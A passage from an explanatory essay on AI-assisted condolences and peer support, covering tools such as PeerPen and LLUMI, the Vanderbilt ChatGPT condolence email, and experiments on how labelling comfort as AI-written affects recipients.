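One participant, who moderates a mental health community, imagined a suicidal person discovering that a reply came from an AI and thinking "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the person might feel worse than if nobody had answered.

Participants also worried that if everyone knew a tool like PeerPen existed, people would start to wonder whether any given comment was genuine, even one written without AI. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". It can happen even if the AI replies are good and there are few of them, as long as readers can't tell which ones they are.

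The invented condolence example from the first section shows how this would work. In it, a text that took twenty minutes raised the reader's confidence that the sender cared from 50% to 75%, while one that took twenty seconds raised it to only 54%. Suppose the reader thinks four in ten people, caring or not, have an assistant that cuts the work to twenty seconds, but can't tell which people have one. A text would then arrive from 92% of friends who care (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95) and 50% of those who don't much care (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8), so the reader should end up about 65% confident. The reader's confidence in a friend who spent the full twenty minutes would be ten points lower because other people might have used an assistant.

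These are supporters' expectations rather than recipients' reactions. A few participants had sought support online themselves, but none received an AI-assisted reply in the study, and Kim and colleagues say that such reflections are not direct evidence of how support seekers would feel. The sample may also have been more favourable to AI than peer supporters in general, because several people contacted during recruitment criticised the idea and declined to take part.

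In the closest evidence from actual recipients, the reaction was milder than the moderator predicted. Users in Koko's 2018 experiment rated replies lower when a bot presented them as its own, but still called about half of them "good". But that experiment involved brief posts about stressful situations, and users were told from the start that they were dealing with a bot. Someone in a suicidal crisis who feels deceived might react very differently, and an average rating could hide the fact that a few people were badly hurt.

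One recorded case also resembles spillover. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), mental health professionals reviewed chats by human peer supporters who had access to AI suggestions. One counsellor found a supporter's messages so scripted that he wondered whether the researchers had planted an AI to test him. The supporter was human and, the counsellor noted, had ignored better suggestions from the AI. But the counsellor knew that AI was part of the study, which probably made him more suspicious than an ordinary reader would be.

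### What the suggestions get wrong

Sim and colleagues had 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore each chat for about half an hour with a distressed client simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. After each of the client's messages, the same model suggested an open question, an empathetic response and a line of reassurance or guidance. Six professionals, most of them counsellors, then reviewed recordings of the chats.

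Nine supporters used the suggestions at least once. They usually adapted a suggestion (21 times) or blended several (9 times), and seldom sent one unchanged (6 times). They were much more active in reworking suggestions than HAILEY's users, perhaps because they had more training or because they were in a live conversation.

They complained that suggestions sometimes arrived after the supporter had already written a reply, and that some stayed the same for several turns while the conversation moved on. Supporters called some lines generic or "textbook", and one worried that telling someone "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early could make them dependent. The professionals noticed that the reassurance and guidance often moved too quickly to a solution before acknowledging the client's feelings, and that a line meant to normalise a problem, such as "it is part of growing", can dismiss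 it.

The supporters made some of the same mistakes without the AI's help. The professionals criticised many of them for giving advice too soon, and one supporter moved on after the client mentioned wanting to "escape from all these", a possible sign of risk. In some chats the professionals thought the AI's suggestions were better than what the supporter wrote. It is therefore fair to compare an AI draft with an ordinary volunteer's reply, which may also be hasty or formulaic. The professionals were also applying clinical standards, and Sim and colleagues caution that practical advice or a personal story may be appropriate from a peer.

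### Tuning a model on upvotes

One way to make suggestions less generic is to train a model on what a support community values. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. PeerPen's buttons use the two resulting models. Both are built on Mistral-7B, an open model small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers.

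The researchers trained the drafting model in three stages:

1. It learned to imitate 42,503 well-rated comments, up to three per post.
2. It learned from pairs of replies to the same post, through a method called direct preference optimization. Training adjusts the model so that the better reply in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Here "better" mostly meant a comment among the top 2% by votes, and "worse" one among the bottom 15%. In other pairs, the model's own earlier attempts served as the worse reply to popular human comments.
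3. It learned from 675 further pairs, which the researchers built from paid online raters' scores for Reddit comments, replies by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and the model's own replies.

Votes are an imperfect guide to good support because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, they can reward visibility, style or whatever feels good to bystanders rather than to the person in distress. The third stage also departs from the community's preferences. The paid raters scored both kinds of AI reply well above the Reddit comments, so most of the "better" replies in that stage were probably written by AI.

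Raters of this kind gave the finished model's drafts 4.06 out of 5 for building a sense of connection, against 1.94 for the original comments. The drafts were longer than the human comments (331 words on average against 215), more repetitive and much more formal. This fits one PeerPen user's fear of "very monotonous responses" if everyone on Reddit had the tool. Even a reply that raters find warm can seem stale to a support seeker who gets several like it under the same post.

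The researchers trained the model behind the "Improve" button on GPT-5-nano's rewrites of real comments rather than on votes. They told GPT-5-nano to make the comments more supportive and to avoid clinical language, emojis and crisis hotline recommendations. Raters preferred the trained model's revision to the original in 82% of 211 comparisons, but rated it only 2.67 out of 5 for keeping the original writer's voice. PeerPen's users, rating their own revised replies on a similar question, averaged 4.22. The most likely reason is that PeerPen splits a revision into separate edits and lets people reject the ones that don't sound like them. If so, a tool's design can preserve a supporter's voice even when the underlying model doesn't.

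### The privacy of a pasted post

When a volunteer pastes a post into an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT, the developer holds the post under terms that the volunteer accepted but the support seeker may never have seen. Even without a name, a post can contain a diagnosis, a workplace or a family conflict that identifies its author. A volunteer can avoid most of this risk by asking a general question, such as how to answer someone who feels trapped in a job, but the suggestions will be less specific.

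Kim and colleagues present LLUMI as a safer option because a platform can host it in-house and keep posts away from outside companies. In the earlier HAILEY study and the PeerPen study, the AI also ran inside a purpose-built site. Hosting the model in-house settles where the data goes, but a platform would still have to make the other decisions listed in the PeerPen paper, including which posts the model can process, how long the system keeps them, who can see them and whether it learns from a volunteer's past writing.

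Developing these tools also raises a privacy question. Someone who posts publicly about wanting to die has accepted that strangers will read the post, but has not thereby agreed to help train a writing tool. HAILEY's researchers obtained the posts with TalkLife's consent and removed user identifiers before training. LLUMI's researchers used public Reddit posts, removed identifying information and did not release the raw data. But they relied on GPT-5-nano, a commercial cloud model, to write the training revisions, so even the in-house alternative depended on an outside company's model processing people's posts.

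### Rules for AI-written replies

Kim and colleagues argue that one member's willingness to use AI doesn't mean the rest of the community has agreed to it, and that moderators and members should help decide whether to allow it. Communities may well decide differently. Several moderators refused to let the researchers recruit in their communities, citing their members' vulnerability and existing norms about research.

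The researchers suggest that platforms let each community choose its own settings. A forum could, for example, let AI revise messages but not draft them, or turn off AI help for high-risk posts. Turning it off for those posts would require a reliable way to recognise them. HAILEY's filter searched for set phrases and missed a post about self-harm whose author had put spaces between the letters of "cut".

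For disclosure, they propose that platforms record how each reply was written and distinguish AI-generated, AI-revised and lightly assisted replies. This would be far more informative than Koko's note that a message was "written in collaboration with kokobot". They also suggest a setting that lets support seekers say whether they want AI-assisted replies. Of their proposals, this comes closest to informed consent, because people can refuse AI assistance before anyone answers and still get help from a human.

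These controls work only for tools the platform provides. If a volunteer pastes in a draft from an outside assistant, the platform has no record of it, and the reply appears without a label. Labels could even encourage this, since a volunteer who expects a labelled reply to be received badly can use ChatGPT in another window instead. A community that offers its own tool therefore has a reason to keep the labels fair to people who accepted one suggested phrase, but it still has to rely on volunteers to be honest about using outside tools.

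## Vanderbilt's AI-written condolence email

In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting at another university and credited ChatGPT in a line at the end. Students learned from that line that the senders had used AI, and the disclosure angered them. In the Koko case, it's hard to establish what users knew about the AI.

The shooting at Michigan State University killed three students and injured five others. The Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, sent the email on 16 February. Nicole Joseph, an associate dean, signed it with Hasina Mohyuddin, an assistant dean, and Chenxi Zhu, a graduate assistant. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months earlier.

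### The email and its credit line

CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* quotes the email's opening, which calls "the recent Michigan shootings" a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other". Much of what followed was about inclusion in general. The email recommended "a culture of respect and understanding" and called inclusion "an ongoing process that requires ongoing effort and commitment". It closed by urging readers to come together as a community to "honor the victims of this tragedy".

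In *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, published in the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, Perrotta (2023) pointed out that the email referred to several shootings when there had been only one. Perrotta also noted that the body of the email contained nothing specific to Vanderbilt except one mention of Peabody. According to an ABC News report reproduced on the apicciano blog, the email also had no list of campus resources for upset students and seemed less personal than an earlier message from the university's vice provost.

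The credit appeared in small print near the signatures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), it read "(Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023)". This is an academic citation, in which "personal communication" refers to letters and conversations that readers can't look up. A citation tells readers where words came from, but a student reading about a shooting might care more about what the three signatories had done themselves. This is unclear from the citation, because "paraphrase" could mean that they reworded ChatGPT's text or that ChatGPT reworded theirs. Joseph Sexton, a Peabody senior, told Perrotta that nobody could know "precisely what was paraphrased" and that such a citation would lose marks in any class he had taken.

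### The apologies and the review

Joseph apologised by email the next evening for using ChatGPT, which she called "poor judgment", but stood by the message of inclusivity. She wrote that generating such a message "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values.

Camilla Benbow, the dean of Peabody, apologised on 18 February in an email quoted by The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023), saying she was "deeply troubled" that a message from her administration had "so missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy". She added that she and the university's other administrators hadn't known about the message before it went out, and that it had bypassed the college's usual review. Joseph and Mohyuddin stepped back from their roles while Benbow's office looked into what had happened.

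Both returned on 11 April. Benbow told the college she was confident that "we have addressed the issues" but gave no details, citing the privacy of those involved, The Vanderbilt Hustler reported. Samuel Lu, a Peabody student who had criticised the email in February, now called it "a careless mistake" and saw no purpose in a longer suspension.

The credit line also made people suspicious of other official messages, which is close to the "authorship spillover" that PeerPen's users feared. Perrotta's newspaper asked whether ChatGPT had written any more of the university's statements. A spokesperson replied that the university doesn't use AI to generate messages, although one of its offices had done so the day before. The paper also ran three emails through an OpenAI detection tool, which rated the condolence email as likely AI-generated, the vice provost's message as unlikely and Joseph's apology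 as very unlikely. OpenAI reported that the tool correctly flagged only 26% of AI-written text, so the low ratings were weak evidence that the other two emails were written without AI.

### Which objections depended on the credit line

Some students objected that nobody had stopped to think about the shooting. Lu found it hard to take the message seriously because the sender "didn't even take the time" to express genuine thoughts and feelings. Without the line crediting the AI, he would probably have assumed that someone had taken the time. Leaving out that line would therefore have prevented the objection without changing whether it was true.

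The credit line doesn't prove the charge either, since a person can spend an hour working on a draft with ChatGPT. The plural "shootings" is better evidence. ChatGPT couldn't search the web at the time, so any facts about Michigan State had to come from whoever wrote the prompt or edited the result, and three people signed an email that got a basic fact wrong. But people also make such mistakes without ChatGPT, and the error doesn't show how long anyone spent on the message.

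The email was also generic, which students could tell without the credit line. Jackson Davis, another Peabody senior, told Perrotta that universities routinely release "milquetoast, mealymouthed statements", and called the email "more of a mask-off moment than any sort of revelation". He thought the email resembled what administrators had always sent, and the credit line only made this obvious. Without that line, students would probably have been indifferent to the email. It would still have lacked the list of resources, the failing most likely to have mattered to a student who needed help that day.

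Other students objected that an office responsible for community had handed its own task to a machine. One critic saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. Many outlets attribute this line to Laith Kayat, a senior whose sister attended Michigan State, because The Vanderbilt Hustler did so at first. The later version of Perrotta's article credits it to Bethanie Stauffer, a 2022 graduate. Sexton went furthest, objecting to the email "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel" and asking whether the university would do the same if a student died. Hiding the use of AI would have prevented this complaint only until someone found out, and then the office would also have had to answer for the concealment.

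Leaving out the credit would have spared the office most of the criticism without improving the email. A satirical article in the Vanderbilt Political Review joked that the administration had failed because "they forgot to delete the phrase", but an administrator at another university could take that lesson seriously. Joseph and Mohyuddin disclosed the use of AI voluntarily, as far as the reports show, and spent more than seven weeks away from their roles after the email. A sender who had deleted that one line of small print might have faced no consequences.

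The Vanderbilt case can't show how much of the anger came from the disclosure and how much from the weak text, because the two appeared together. Sexton would presumably still have objected even if the office had described the shooting correctly, acknowledged students with family at Michigan State, listed the counselling services and explained that ChatGPT had helped with a first draft that all three signatories then rewrote. Lu might not have objected to that email, because the text would have shown that somebody had thought about its readers.

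### Experiments on apologies from companies

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI label from the effect of the message itself. Lim, Schneider and colleagues did this in 2025 with a fictitious company's apology for a data breach. According to the summary in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), participants who learned that the press release was "generated with the assistance of ChatGPT" found it less sincere and less empathetic, and were less willing to forgive the company. The apology was otherwise identical, and the label's wording is close to Vanderbilt's credit line, so a better email from Peabody would probably still have been received less well with the credit than without it.

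*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 464 participants. Each read a company's apology written in either a warm or a competent tone. The researchers attributed the apology to an AI, to a person or to no one. Participants felt more negative emotions and rated the apology as less sincere when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a person. A warm tone made the apology attributed to a person seem even more sincere, and it reduced the negative effects of the AI label.

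Researchers at the University of Kansas found no such benefit from tone. They invented the Chunky Chocolate Company, whose product had made people sick after an employee tampered with it. They told some readers that a person had written the company's news release and others that an AI had. The release was sympathetic, apologetic or purely informational, and one of the researchers, Ayman Alhammad, had written every version. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*, readers rated the release as more credible and effective when they thought a person had written it, whatever its tone. PsyPost describes the differences as statistically significant but "not massive", and notes that participants did recognise the tones when asked. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Warm wording could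 plausibly make readers more willing to forgive a company without making its account more believable.

*The AI-Authorship Effect*, by Colleen Kirk and Julian Givi, provides the most detailed evidence on when the label matters. It reports seven preregistered experiments on emotional messages from businesses and their employees. *Are Messages From Robots Trustworthy?* (Campo, 2024) describes one scenario, in which a salesperson sells someone a set of weights and then sends them a heartfelt note about how inspiring the purchase was. Participants who believed an AI had written the note were less likely to recommend the shop and more likely to take their business elsewhere. Kirk and Givi traced this to a feeling that the message was inauthentic and to moral disgust, a sense that it violated the reader's principles; Kayat also called Peabody's use of ChatGPT "disgusting."

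The effect was weaker when the message was factual and when the AI had only edited it. Vanderbilt's ambiguous credit line may therefore have made the reaction worse, because readers who couldn't tell whether AI had edited or drafted the email could assume it had drafted it. The effect also shrank when the AI signed the message itself. This suggests that people object more to a human claiming a feeling in machine-written words than to the words being machine-written. A university could hardly apply this finding, because a condolence email signed by ChatGPT would give little comfort, even though it would be honest about its author.

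The effect reversed when participants believed that the sender was reusing a message written by someone else, and they judged a person who copied emotional words more harshly than an AI. Administrators have long been able to adapt an old condolence statement to a new tragedy. If readers knew that a dean had recycled last year's email, they might judge it more harshly than one from ChatGPT. The reversal may not extend to ghostwriting, because a speechwriter produces new words for the occasion.

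All of these experiments differ from the Vanderbilt case in ways that could make reactions stronger or weaker. A company that leaks data or sells tainted chocolate is asking forgiveness for its own failure, so customers have a reason to look for fake remorse, whereas Peabody had done nothing wrong before it sent the email. But participants reading about an invented company had little at stake, while Kayat's sister was a student at the university where the shooting happened.

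### Whether an institution owes what a friend owes

The experiments show that people care when an institution uses AI to write condolences. They may care less than they would if a friend did, since they already know that staff draft official condolences, but none of the experiments compares the same condolence from a friend and from an institution.

Emotional language may itself lead readers to hold an institution to a higher standard, closer to the one they apply to a friend. *When customers know it's AI* describes an experiment in which people judged identical replies from a food delivery service to routine and emotional complaints. They thought AI was competent to handle routine complaints but reacted badly to its humanlike sympathy in reply to emotional ones, especially once they knew the source. The researchers argue that customers judge a routine reply by whether it follows a fair procedure,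 and an emotional one by whether the relationship seems authentic. According to USC Marshall, Peter Cardon's workplace research similarly found that employees tolerate routine AI-written emails from managers but are harsher about sympathy emails, for which they expect the sender to have done some "emotional labor".

Not all of Vanderbilt's students applied that standard. Lu did when he asked for the sender's genuine feelings. Sexton's complaint was about the institution, because he thought that automating messages about grief treated students as "more customers than a community". Kayat told the university's leaders to "Do more. Do anything." He wanted action against gun violence, which even an email Joseph had written herself wouldn't have provided.

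Official condolences are also weaker evidence of care than a friend's message, because a university will usually issue a statement after a tragedy whether or not anyone in the office feels much about it, while a friend who doesn't care may well send nothing. One student told Bloomberg, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, that Vanderbilt seemed to have written "merely out of obligation". A reader who already believes this learns little from any statement about how much anyone at the university cares, whoever drafts it. *Image Repair Differences Between Human and AI-Generated Messaging* (2026) reports an experiment in which fans of the Chicago White Sox read the owner's real apology for a season with 121 losses, an AI-written apology or none at all. It found no significant differences between the three groups, which hints that such messages can achieve little. A losing season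 isn't a tragedy, though, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Readers can reasonably expect that some responsible person at an institution considered the event and the people it affected. Traditional ghostwriting usually meets this expectation, because the speechwriter has to think about the occasion and someone with authority approves the text. Cameron Piercy, one of the Kansas researchers, said the public "can't hang responsibility on a machine". Under Vanderbilt's usual review, more people would have read the draft before students did, and one of them might have noticed that there had been only one shooting.

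Expectations may also change as AI-written messages become common. Kirk and Givi found a smaller penalty when participants believed that AI writes most marketing messages, so the same credit line might cause less outrage now than it did in early 2023. But in the food delivery experiment, people who were more familiar with generative AI were more critical of AI-generated sympathy, perhaps because they knew how easily tools like ChatGPT can produce it.

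## Experiments that change only who is said to have written the comfort

Psychologists have also run experiments on personal messages of comfort, controlling both the wording and who recipients think wrote them. In most of these, people rate a reply lower when they think an AI wrote it, typically by a third to a half of a standard deviation. People also tend to prefer an AI's wording to a stranger's, and in one experiment that measured both effects, the two roughly cancelled out.

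### Separating the words from the label

If every reply were labelled truthfully, a low rating for the AI could mean that it wrote badly or that recipients disliked the label, so researchers vary the real author and the label separately. Some recipients get a reply written by an AI, and others get one written by a person. Within each group, the researchers choose at random whether to credit each reply to an AI or a person. The label effect is the difference in ratings between the two labels, averaged over the real authors. The wording effect is the difference in ratings between the real authors, averaged over the labels.

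Two of the four combinations involve deceiving participants. In one, the recipient reads an AI's words and believes a person wrote them, as the bereaved friend in the first section does.

### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people recruited online to describe aloud a complex situation they were dealing with. The researchers kept the 501 descriptions detailed enough to answer. Either another recruit or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, then wrote a reply to each, and the researchers kept the two kinds of reply similar in length. Of the people who gave descriptions, 456 came back to read the reply to their own situation, under a label crediting either Bing Chat or another participant. They rated from 1 to 7 how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average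 of the six ratings is the score for "feeling heard".

A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reproduces the results from the paper's public data. Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 and the human replies 5.17, so the AI's wording raised the average by 0.57 points. Replies labeled as AI-written averaged 5.13 and those labeled as human-written 5.81, so the AI label lowered the average by 0.68 points (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.94).

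The gap between the two labels is 0.49 times the typical spread of individual scores, a measure called Cohen's d that lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen recipient who saw the human label would feel more heard than one who saw the AI label about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

| Comparison | Difference in feeling heard (d) | 95% interval |
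|---|---|---|
| AI's reply: human label minus AI label | 0.52 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Person's reply: human label minus AI label | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Human label on both: AI's reply minus person's reply | 0.45 | 0.18 to 0.68 |
| True label on both: AI's reply minus person's reply | −0.08 | −0.34 to 0.20 |

When both labels were true, Bing Chat and the human strangers did about equally well, although the interval is consistent with a modest advantage for either. But an AI's reply labeled as human did better than a reply a person had written. This is a problem for anyone who wants senders to disclose, because a sender who cares only about the recipient's reaction benefits from using AI only if they hide it, at least if disclosure means attributing the whole message to the AI.

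Labelling a reply as AI-written also hurt it just as much when a human had written it as when an AI had. Someone who writes every word alone could therefore lose a good deal if the recipient wrongly concludes that an AI wrote the message. In Sim and colleagues' study, one counsellor suspected this of a human peer supporter.

The AI label had its largest effect on how connected recipients felt to the responder, lowering that rating by 0.93 points. It lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32 points, and recipients who saw the label still mostly thought the reply had the facts right.

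In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions. Such suggestions may do less to make someone feel heard. The human responders were untrained recruits, so the AI's advantage is over the average stranger. USC (2024), the researchers' university, reports that the label had less effect on people with more positive attitudes towards AI, and that some recipients felt uneasy on learning that an AI had written something so empathetic.

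### Nine studies of AI-written replies

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and the researchers varied only whether the label said it came from a human or an AI. The wording differed because each reply answered a different person's experience, but with random assignment, the two groups should have received equally good replies on average.

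In the first study, the researchers told participants they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Each participant described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote back. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the original label effect as d = 0.34 for empathy and d = 0.43 for "positivity resonance", a measure of whether the exchange felt mutually warm, uplifting and trusting.

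Zhao repeated the study with 272 participants and a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an effect on empathy of 0.47. Participants gave the supposedly human replies an average of 9.15 out of 10 and the AI-labelled ones 8.46. So people liked the replies very much even when they were labelled as AI-written, and somewhat more when they thought a person had written them.

Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern with longer and shorter replies, different delays and several language models. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, participants who believed a human had replied also reported more comfort, validation and happiness, and less anger, distress and annoyance.

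The effect depended on what kind of empathy the reply expressed. Rubin and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring about the person and wanting to help). In one set of studies, they instructed the AI to emphasise one of the three. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that cognitive replies were rated almost the same under both labels, while affective and motivational replies were rated higher when participants thought a person had written them. Zhao's replication found a similar pattern, in which the gap for cognitive empathy was smaller and not statistically significant.

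This matters for condolence notes, which consist largely of affective and motivational statements such as "I'm heartbroken for you" and "I'm here if you need anything". An AI can accurately describe why a funeral is hard, and readers may not mind that an AI wrote the description, but a claim to share someone's grief is true only if somebody shares it. Morris gave a similar reason for withdrawing Koko's GPT-3 feature.

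### Waiting for a person to read the message

Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the person's reply. They expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

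A two-year wait is unrealistic, and someone with an urgent problem might choose differently. But some participants were willing to wait just for a person to read their story, even if no reply followed, and better wording in a reply can't satisfy that wish.

A sender who uses AI can still satisfy it by taking in what happened before opening the assistant, but a volunteer who pastes in an unread post can't. Both messages would carry the same "AI" label.

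### When recipients suspect that AI helped

The result most relevant to AI-assisted messages concerns participants who believed that a person had replied to them. When asked how much they thought an AI had helped that person, those who suspected more help perceived less empathy and support and reported fewer positive emotions. Nobody had prompted their suspicion, and it was correct, because an AI had written the replies in full.

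This finding is weaker than the label effect because the researchers didn't assign suspicion at random. A participant who found a reply stale might have concluded that an AI had helped, in which case the disappointment would have caused the suspicion rather than the reverse. Distrust of online studies might also lead people both to suspect AI and to give everything low ratings.

Zhao's replication mostly addressed a different question from the original study, though its result appears to conflict. Zhao tested whether suspecting help from the other kind of author (AI for a supposed human, a human for a supposed AI) lowered ratings more under the human label than under the AI label, and found no statistically significant difference (p = .28). Within the human-label group alone, however, the published coefficients imply that each standard deviation of extra suspicion went with a rating about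 0.31 points lower (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.60). This evidence is thin and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it supports the original result.

Zhao suggests that the small sample may explain the non-significant result, or that people now accept others' use of AI as long as a person is still behind the reply. In a statement quoted in Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, Perry, senior author on the original paper, instead expects something like the "authorship spillover" that PeerPen's users feared. The original data fit her concern, because participants discounted replies when they merely suspected AI use.

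### Choosing a person but rating the AI higher

The experiments described so far mostly assigned people a source of comfort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht let participants choose the source and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first three studies, participants repeatedly imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it.

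In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers then got real replies to up to two of those situations from OpenAI's GPT-4o or a person recruited online.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Participants | Human chosen | AI's lead in rated quality or empathy (points) | AI's lead in perceived effort (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
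| 1 | Student research assistants | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Selected good writers and crisis responders | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Online recruits, answering real situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Participants chose a person more often than the AI in all four studies, but rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose the AI. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for people was mild, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

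The AI's lead was large over student assistants who had each written 40 replies to imaginary people, but small over writers selected for their skill or trained to answer crisis calls. A friend who knows the recipient might do better than any of these writers, since none of them had any shared history with the people they wrote to.

The ratings also have a selection problem. Participants rated the AI only when they had chosen to try it, perhaps for situations where they thought it would do well. The comparison in the fourth study uses ratings from 119 people who had received a reply from each source. This excludes anyone who chose a person every time, and so leaves out the people most averse to AI.

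This may partly explain why Wenger and colleagues found an advantage for openly labelled AI, while Yin and colleagues found no difference. GPT-4o was also newer than the model behind Bing Chat.

The two findings in the paradox may not conflict. People chose who would respond before they saw a reply, and they may have chosen a human because they wanted a person to know what had happened to them. They then judged whether the reply was caring and made them feel comforted. Someone can want a human reader and still notice that the AI's paragraph was better written. The AI replies also did not consistently score higher than high-quality human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected participants felt to the responder.

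### Where the studies disagree

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the literature as "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate an AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate the same language as less empathic when they attribute it to an AI. They still tend to prefer human empathy when they can choose. The review's four authors include Inzlicht, who has written in praise of empathic AI, and Perry, who has argued that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, so its summary has support from both sides of the debate.

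According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the review covers 23 studies. In most of them, outside raters read replies to short descriptions of someone else's trouble. A companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools results on the two effects separately, which is sensible because a study can provide useful evidence about one effect and little about the other.

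*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew which were which, so a truthful label needn't erase the AI's advantage in wording. The label may still have had an effect, which the study couldn't isolate because the researchers never put a human label on an AI's reply.

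The main evidence against a substantial label effect is *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). The researchers used advice written for a friend facing a possible breakup, half of it by people and half by GPT-4. They picked the 50 texts of each kind that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, so that an AI label would be less likely to look obviously true or false. In the first of two experiments, 641 participants each rated up to five texts under a human label, an AI label or no label.

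Participants preferred the AI's advice for overall quality (d = 0.41), for recognising the friend's feelings (0.50) and for apparent motivation to help (0.34). The labels made no statistically significant difference at the researchers' strict threshold of p < .01. Festor and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than who people believe wrote the advice.

Their data are compatible with a small label effect, though. The AI's advice averaged 4.13 on the five-point quality scale under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label, a gap of just over a fifth of a standard deviation. The human-written advice also did slightly worse under the AI label. The researchers had excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly. That makes it more likely that the rest believed the label, but it can also make the groups less comparable.

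Perhaps people care less about the author when the advice is for someone else. Festor and colleagues' participants judged texts about a stranger's relationship, while Rubin and colleagues' participants had just described a painful experience of their own. But Koko's 2018 experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its users were seeking support for their own problems, yet its nine-point gap in "good" ratings converts to a d of only about 0.2. The conversion is rough because Koko's users chose among three ratings instead of using a long scale. A reasonable reading of all these results is that the label effect is real, usually small to moderate, and quite sensitive to the setting.

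### Empathy as a forecast

*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) argues that people value empathy partly because it helps them predict how someone will treat them later. A friend who spends an evening on your problem shows that they would probably help again. An AI-written reply takes almost no effort, and an AI-edited one takes less than it appears to, so on this view both lose credibility as "costly signals".

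This extends the first section's argument about effort, because the recipient also wants to know whether they can turn to the sender in the future. Perry reports that experiments varying the effort of the storyteller and the responder support the idea. In them, perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

Wenger and colleagues' results complicate this account, because their participants thought the AI put in more effort than the humans. Perhaps participants answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how long and careful the reply looked. They still gave the AI less credit for that effort. In the second study, a reply rated one point higher on effort scored 1.00 points higher on empathy if it came from a person and 0.59 points higher if it came from the AI. These are correlations between ratings each participant gave at the same time, so liking a reply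 could also have made it seem more effortful.

A bigger difficulty is that recipients in these experiments could expect nothing more from the responder. If they only wanted to predict how the responder would treat them later, they should have cared little whether an anonymous participant or an AI had written the message. They may have cared out of habit, because the people who comfort us usually stay in our lives. Or they may have valued human attention for its own sake, as the people who were willing to wait just to have their story read apparently did. If Perry is right, the label effect should be larger between friends, who have a future together, than between strangers.

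A general distrust of machines is another possible explanation. Ong and colleagues mention it, and Wenger and colleagues accept that their results may reflect a wider aversion to algorithms. But distrust alone doesn't explain why Rubin and colleagues found almost no gap for cognitive empathy. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) also gives evidence against it. It reports that over 1,500 Americans found policy messages equally persuasive whether the label credited an AI or a human expert, although most believed the label. Persuasion is not the same as comfort, but people who disliked anything from an AI should presumably have resisted its arguments too. Who wrote a message may matter more for comfort than for argument because "I'm so sorry" is partly a claim about the speaker.

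### Strangers, short exchanges and "AI" labels

Almost all of this evidence concerns strangers, so it applies more directly to a peer-support platform than to a condolence text, where the recipient already has years of evidence about whether the sender cares. That history could weaken the label effect, because a friend who came to the funeral has already shown that they care. It could also strengthen the effect, because the recipient expected more from a friend.

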